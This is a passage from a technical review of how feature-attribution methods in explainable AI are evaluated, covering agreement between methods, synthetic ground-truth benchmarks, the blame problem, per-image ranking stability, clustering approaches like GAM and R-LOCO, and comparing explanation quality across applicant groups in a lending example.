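Three of the replacements (the average value of land, the random local value and the patch from another image) gave similar maps. Most of each image is land, so all three usually fill the patch with something like land. This makes them nearly the same experiment, so their agreement should not be counted as three separate confirmations.

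Schlegel and Hänsch then removed areas of the images, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how well the network still found the water. They had sorted the images into five groups by how much water they contained and how the scores were distributed. In two groups, performance fell quickly, so the three similar maps had identified areas that the network needed. In the other three groups, performance fell only slightly at first, which suggests that the maps had missed what the network relied on. The maps resembled one another in both cases.

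However, the removal test probably favours any map that ranks water first, because it replaces water with land and then measures how much of the water the network still finds. The test set also had only 44 images across the five groups. The failures are therefore less certain than the reason for the agreement.

Researchers can produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. *EXAGREE* instead searches among models of similar accuracy for one whose explanations suit the people who will use it. Both approaches may produce models that are easier to explain. But if developers chose a model because its explanations agree, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

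Disagreement doesn't show that a method is wrong, either. Researchers who study language models had used rank correlations with other methods to argue for or against treating *attention weights* as explanations. These weights show how strongly a network links words. In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared several methods across tasks and networks and found that in most cases none of them agreed. They conclude that rank correlation is largely uninformative about a method's quality.

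### Tests with known answers

To find out whether methods that agree are also right, researchers need cases where they know the correct attribution. They create these cases in three main ways.

Researchers can generate data from a known rule and train a model on it. *AGOP-IxG* uses 20 features, only five of which affect the outcome in its linear dataset. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package, inserts a distinctive pattern into an otherwise uninformative time series and records its location. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds don't help to identify the shape, so an explanation that highlights them is wrong.

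Researchers can also use a transparent model, such as a logistic regression, and read the correct explanation from its weights. *XAI-Units* (2025) extends this idea by pairing synthetic data with hand-built models whose behavior is known, such as a particular kind of interaction between features.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use a third approach, which measures the answer on the trained model itself. It builds on a dataset of computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as wings and a beak. Because the images are synthetic, researchers can produce the same bird without its wings instead of painting over them, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that undermine ordinary removal tests. The importance of part $S_j$ is the change in the model's output:

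$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations. Earlier tests with known answers also gave mixed results. No method matched the correct values on average in Ayad and colleagues' study of decision trees. Integrated Gradients did best on the Jagged Boundary data.

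Even when a benchmark has a known answer, that answer depends on what its designers chose to measure. Three of their definitions give different answers for applicant A when applied to the lender's model.

| Definition of the correct attribution | Answer for applicant A | A method that gets it right |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, as in OpenXAI | (3, 1) | Plain gradient |
| Each weight times the feature's value | (0.3, 2) | Gradient times input |
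| Each weight times the distance from the average, as a share of the total size, as in *AGOP-IxG* | (0.73, 0.27) | Shapley values against the average, rescaled in the same way |

Measuring the correct importance of features by removing them also involves a choice. If a model outputs the larger of two features and both equal 1, setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, so by this measure the correct importance of each is zero. Shapley values would give each feature 0.5.

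### The blame problem

Tests on synthetic data have another weakness, which Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls the *blame problem* in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. An explanation may get a poor score because the model has not learned the rule that generated the data. The same problem may affect tests on the Jagged Boundary data and on Ayad and colleagues' decision trees.

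Akhavan Rahnama gives an example from OpenXAI's synthetic data, which consists of several clusters of points. For one cluster, the known answer is that the horizontal feature doesn't matter. But a neural network trained on the data uses that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbour, so an explanation that correctly reports this would get a lower score.

High accuracy reduces the blame problem but doesn't remove it. *xaitimesynth* assumes that if only one pattern in the data distinguishes the classes, an accurate model probably uses that pattern. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which part of the pattern the model uses. The assumption is much weaker when several features are informative, because a model can be accurate using either of two near-duplicates, such as savings and bank balance. Thackshanaramana found large differences in attributions even between models that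 predicted the same class. *AGOP-IxG* scores methods only on cases that the network classifies correctly, about 840 to 920 of every 1,000, but the network may have reached some of those answers in an unexpected way.

Akhavan Rahnama argues that a poor result in a removal test, randomisation test or human trial doesn't show whether the explanation is at fault, and that only transparent models avoid this problem. A transparent model's weights describe it directly, so any mismatch is an error in the explanation. He prefers to multiply each weight by the feature's value, because the weights alone would give every observation the same correct explanation. This reason isn't decisive, since the slope of the lender's model really is the same for every applicant.

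Akhavan Rahnama acknowledges that success on a transparent model, such as a logistic regression, doesn't guarantee success on a neural network, and people use attribution methods on models they can't read. Many methods also give the same results on linear models, which makes these models poor tests for separating good methods from bad ones. Handcrafted nonlinear models, like those in *XAI-Units*, are more demanding. The approach of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also largely avoids the blame problem, despite using synthetic data, because it takes the correct answer from the trained model's responses.

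### When agreement is informative

The meaning of agreement between methods depends on what the methods have in common. If two algorithms estimate the same quantity in different ways, a match suggests that both calculations are accurate. For example, if Tree SHAP and Kernel SHAP treat missing features in the same way, a match between them is good evidence that Kernel SHAP used enough samples, but not evidence that Shapley values are suited to the user's question.

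If the methods compute different quantities, agreement shows that a conclusion doesn't depend on which one is used. For applicant B, the gradient, gradient times input and Shapley values all give income the highest score, so the lender can call income B's main strength without choosing a method. The lender can't do the same for savings, because the methods disagree about it. LIME's agreement with the two SHAP algorithms on the German credit data is informative in this way, although LIME and Kernel SHAP both rely on altered copies of the input and could be distorted by the same unrealistic combinations of values.

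To decide how much weight to give agreement, an analyst could run the candidate methods on handcrafted models that resemble the real one and have known answers, then count how often two methods name the same feature when both are wrong. With 20 features and independent mistakes, this should happen about one time in 19. If it happens half the time, the analyst should treat the two methods' agreement as little more evidence than one method's answer. The rate might be different on the real model, but measuring it this way is still better than assuming that the methods make independent mistakes.

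## Is the whole dataset the right unit of comparison?

An average over a whole dataset can favour one method even though another is much better for a large group of people. Suppose the lender tests two methods on ten thousand applicants and gets these faithfulness scores.

| Applicants | Share | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 20% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Everyone else | 80% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
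| All | 100% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Method A scores 0.05 higher overall, but if the lender uses it for everybody, 2,000 applicants get an explanation that scores 0.35 lower than method B's. Using B for that group and A for everyone else would raise the average by 0.07, to 0.67. That gain is larger than the overall difference between the methods, so in this case finding the group matters more than choosing the method with the higher average.

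### How much the ranking changes from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ranked attribution methods separately for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. They compared four methods and an edge detector on one network, and checked how similar the rankings were using *Krippendorff's alpha*. Psychologists use this statistic to measure whether different raters agree. Here the images take the place of the raters:

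$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random.

With two methods and many images, alpha equals $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the method that wins more often comes first. If every applicant in the lender's example had exactly the scores of their group, A would win for 80% of them and alpha would be 0.36. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. With two methods, alpha reaches 0.65 only when the same method wins on about 90% of the images.

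Tomsett and colleagues found the highest alpha, 0.48, when they replaced the 100 most relevant pixels with an average colour. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which usually ranked low. Without it, alpha was 0.37, and replacing the pixels with random colours lowered it to 0.13. Scores also depended on what the image showed. For example, explanations of frog pictures scored better than others when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, and worse when the least relevant were replaced first.

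Later studies have found both higher and lower values of alpha. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) compared 12 methods on five datasets. On photographs of cars, alpha ranged from 0.07 to 0.61 depending on the metric. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) combined four photographs into a mosaic and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photographs of the right class. For a 50-layer network, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on ImageNet. For an 11-layer network, it stayed below 0.6.

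Low agreement could mean that different images need different methods, or that the test is noisy. If the cause is noise, the overall winner is still the best choice for each image. Gomez and Mouchère's results suggest that noise is part of the problem. In one of their comparisons, on bird photographs, RISE, a method that covers an image with many random masks, ranked first on about 60% of the images. After they trained the network on partly masked images as well, with a loss that discourages overconfidence, RISE ranked first on more than 80%. The original network had probably behaved erratically on the masked images that the test uses. However, the new training lowered alpha for some other metrics and produced a different network to explain.

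Real differences between images probably matter too. Fresz and colleagues found that the methods' scores usually didn't rise and fall together across mosaics, so an image that was hard for one method could be easy for another.

A high alpha isn't always desirable, though. Gevaert and colleagues use alpha to decide which metrics to keep for their small benchmark. In the lender's example, a perfectly accurate metric would have an alpha of only 0.36, because the best method differs between groups of applicants. Selecting metrics for consistency could remove the ones that detect these differences.

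### Clustering the attributions

*Global Attribution Mapping* (GAM) looks for groups of people whose predictions have similar explanations. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe the following procedure:

1. Take the absolute values of each attribution and divide them by their total, so that they become shares.
2. Rank the features in each attribution by their shares.
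3. Measure the distance between every pair of attributions from the differences in their rankings.
4. Choose $K$ attributions at random as representatives, and assign every other attribution to the nearest one.
5. In each cluster, make the member with the smallest total distance to the others the new representative. Repeat the assignment until the clusters settle.

GAM then reports each cluster's representative and how many observations the cluster contains. An analyst can try several values of $K$ and keep the one with the highest *silhouette score*, which is high when members are much closer to their own cluster than to the others.

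One of the two distances that Ibrahim and colleagues propose adds up a penalty for every pair of features that the two attributions put in opposite orders:

$$d(\pi, \sigma) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, \mathbb{1}[\text{opposite orders}], \qquad w_i = \pi_i \sigma_i$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the shares of feature $i$ in the two attributions. The weights are meant to make differences between important features count more, but they can do the opposite. If income and savings have shares of $(0.6, 0.4)$ in one attribution and $(0.4, 0.6)$ in the other, the distance is 0.058. It falls to 0.008 when the shares are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, even though the disagreement is much larger. The other distance, a weighted version of Spearman's rank correlation, has the same flaw. The straight-line distance between the shares would avoid it.

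GAM still recovered the groups in a simple test. Ibrahim and colleagues created data in which only feature A mattered for half the observations and only feature B mattered for the rest. GAM used LIME's attributions and found clusters of 953 and 1,047 observations, each with more than 90% of the weight on the correct feature. When they changed the true split to 75% and 25%, the clusters contained 72% and 28% of the observations.

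However, the cluster sizes depended on the attribution method. On the evenly split data, Integrated Gradients gave clusters of 610 and 1,390, and the results for DeepLIFT varied greatly with the baseline. If two methods produce clusters of different sizes, an analyst can't tell from the sizes alone which method is closer to the truth. Clusters of equal size may contain different applicants, so a comparison should also count how many applicants the clusters share.

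On a mushroom dataset, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT each produced three clusters, but odour, spore colour and how densely the mushrooms grow were among the top features in every cluster. A single mean absolute profile would have given nearly the same information. GAM also discards the signs of attributions, so it could cluster applicants whose income helped them with applicants whose income hurt them.

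### Sorting explanations from best to worst

*AggAtt*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, shows how each method performs at its best, in typical cases and at its worst. It has four steps:

1. Arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, and explain the network's score for the class in the top-left corner.
2. Score each map by the share of its positive attribution that falls in that corner. An even spread scores 0.25.
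3. Sort the maps from best to worst and divide them into six bins, which contain 2%, 3%, 45%, 45%, 3% and 2% of the maps.
4. Average the maps in each bin to make one picture per bin.

The bins at both ends are small because the methods performed consistently on most images but differed clearly in their best and worst cases. Every method did poorly on some images. In many of the worst cases for gradient times input and Grad-CAM, the map highlighted another photograph with features similar to those of the target class. The network may have used those features, so the map isn't necessarily wrong.

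To find definite mistakes, Rao and colleagues changed the network so that only the top-left photograph could affect the score, then put a photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs, although the second could not affect the score. RISE located the correct photograph well on only about half of the images. An average score wouldn't show that these two methods fail in different ways.

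AggAtt sorts the images separately for each method, so the worst 2% for Grad-CAM and the worst 2% for RISE may be entirely different images. The bins show how a method fails but not which method is better for a given group. A lender could instead sort its applicants by the difference between two methods' scores and check whether the applicants at either end have anything in common. Random errors will also push some applicants to the ends, so the lender would have to confirm any pattern on new applicants.

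### Regions where the model behaves alike

Amoukou and Brunel developed their regional method, R-LOCO, because they believe that Shapley values and LIME often attribute importance to features that don't matter for the prediction. Their main example is a model that switches between two formulas:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

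A lender might have a model like this if it judged employees by two features and self-employed applicants by two others. Suppose the features are independent and spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. For an applicant with $x_6 \le 0$, changing $x_3$ has no effect on the output, but its Shapley value is usually not zero. If $x_3$ is known before $x_6$, there is a 50% chance that the second formula applies, so $x_3$ changes the expected output by $x_3/2$. If $x_6$ is known first, $x_3$ changes nothing. The average is $x_3/4$. By the same reasoning, $x_1$ gets $3x_1/4$. With $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_3 = 0.9$, the unused feature $x_3$ gets 0.225, which is more than the 0.15 for $x_1$, which the model does use.

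Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen in any model that applies different linear formulas in different box-shaped regions, even with independent features and exact calculations. But they overstate the result when they say the credited features don't influence the model. Here $x_3$ does affect the output for other applicants. A feature that never affects the output gets a Shapley value of zero when the features are independent.

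The claim about LIME rests on an experiment rather than a proof. In the experiment, LIME gave non-zero scores to features that the model didn't use for the observations in question. But the reported coefficients would make those features irrelevant everywhere, so some of the effect may be sampling noise.

R-LOCO works as follows:

1. Train one model on all the features, and further models that each leave out one feature.
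2. For each observation, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
3. Cluster the observations by these losses.
4. Average the losses within each cluster, and give every member the cluster's averages as its attribution.
5. Assign each new observation to the cluster whose members have the most similar inputs.

In the example, predictions for applicants with $x_6 \le 0$ become less accurate when $x_1$ or $x_2$ is missing, and predictions for the others become less accurate when $x_3$ or $x_4$ is missing. The clustering can therefore separate the two groups without using the formulas.

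Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on this model and two more complicated ones. They counted how many of the features in use for an observation appeared at the top of each method's list, excluding the features that switch between formulas. LOCO, the global version of R-LOCO, gives every observation the same scores.

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
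| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

R-LOCO's advantage shrank as the models became more complicated, mainly because the clusters were less accurate. The 41% figure for Shapley values is surprisingly low. With exact values of $3x_1/4$ and $x_3/4$, the used features should take about 80% of the top places, so the experiment may understate how well Shapley values do. The experiment also left out the plain gradient, which is zero for every unused feature in all three models and would have found the right features every time. But R-LOCO needs only the data and the model's predictions, and it works on decision trees, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

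On two real datasets with tree-based models, R-LOCO was usually best at finding the features whose removal most increased the model's error. But the test favours R-LOCO, because its scores measure how much the error grows without a feature.

R-LOCO can also miss regions that differ only in the direction of an effect. Suppose savings raise the score of one group and lower the score of another by the same amount. Leaving out savings then causes the same loss in both groups, so R-LOCO can't separate them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to the clustering.

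Taking the baseline only from applicants with $x_6 \le 0$ also solves the switching example, without R-LOCO. The Shapley values are then $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the used features and zero for the rest. *GRANITE* (2026) generalises this idea by dividing the data into regions, for example with a decision tree, and restricting each method's baseline to the region to reduce disagreement between methods. Agreement produced this way isn't independent evidence of correctness. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) instead looks for a region whose inputs usually give outputs in a particular range, while inputs outside it usually don't.

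### The case for one method

Using one method for every applicant is simpler and keeps explanations comparable. If the lender explained applicant A with Shapley values and applicant B with the plain gradient, A's income would score $-2.7$ and B's would score 3. Part of that difference would come from the methods, but an applicant comparing the two explanations could not know that.

Small groups also give uncertain results. Suppose the difference between two methods' scores varies from applicant to applicant with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten thousand applicants, the standard error of the average difference is 0.003, so a lead of 0.05 is clear. With 50 applicants, the standard error is 0.042, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

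An analyst who searches through many groups is also likely to find a false exception. If two methods are equally good in 20 separate groups, and the analyst tests each group at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that one method will seem better in at least one group.

### The case for comparing by group

The strongest reason to compare by group is that averages hide failures in small groups. If a method's faithfulness fell from 0.60 to 0.10 for 2% of applicants, its overall average would fall by only 0.01, but a rejected applicant in that group would still get a poor explanation.

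Researchers have found differences of this kind between demographic groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how closely explanations matched the model's predictions on four datasets. The match differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% worse than the average. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six methods on three datasets and found that gaps were more likely with complex, nonlinear models and with some methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A lender that chose one of these methods for its high average could therefore give some groups worse explanations.

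Some groups also need a different explanation, like the applicants with a recent credit inquiry in the home equity data. But the lender can only use a separate method for a group if it can tell in advance who belongs to it. It could group applicants by employment status, for example, but not by whether method B scores higher for them, unless it can predict that from the application.

### What a fair comparison by group requires

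The analyst should use the applicants' data to define the groups before comparing the methods. Groups based on one method's attributions, such as GAM's clusters, may suit that method better than the others. If the analyst searches for groups, they can use half of the data for the search and the other half for the comparison.

The analyst should test both methods on the same applicants, after running Sarpong and Commey's checks on outputs and baselines. For image networks, both methods should also explain the same part of the network. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last layers, which is easier than tracing the output back to individual pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the last layers too, it located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM.

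The test may also be harder in one group than in another. Replacing income with its average barely changes the data of people with average incomes, so their predictions will hardly change even if the explanation is right. A score of 0.40 in one group and 0.65 in another therefore doesn't prove that the first group gets worse explanations. The analyst can partly correct for this by subtracting the score of a random explanation in each group. Comparing the two methods within each group is safer, because both are tested on the same people. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses four measures of faithfulness because such measures often disagree.

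The results should include each group's scores as well as the gaps between groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) measures the largest gap between any group and the average, and the mean gap between groups. In the lender's example, if gaps count in either direction, methods A and B both have a largest gap of 0.20 and a gap between the groups of 0.25, even though A serves the smaller group worse and B serves it better. A method that was equally bad for every group would have no gap.

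Finally, each group needs enough people. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the analyst needs about 280 applicants in a group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. If there are 20 groups and the analyst uses a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the number rises to about 540 per group. Splitting the lender's ten thousand applicants into 20 equal groups would give 500 in each, which is slightly too few, and many real groups are much smaller.
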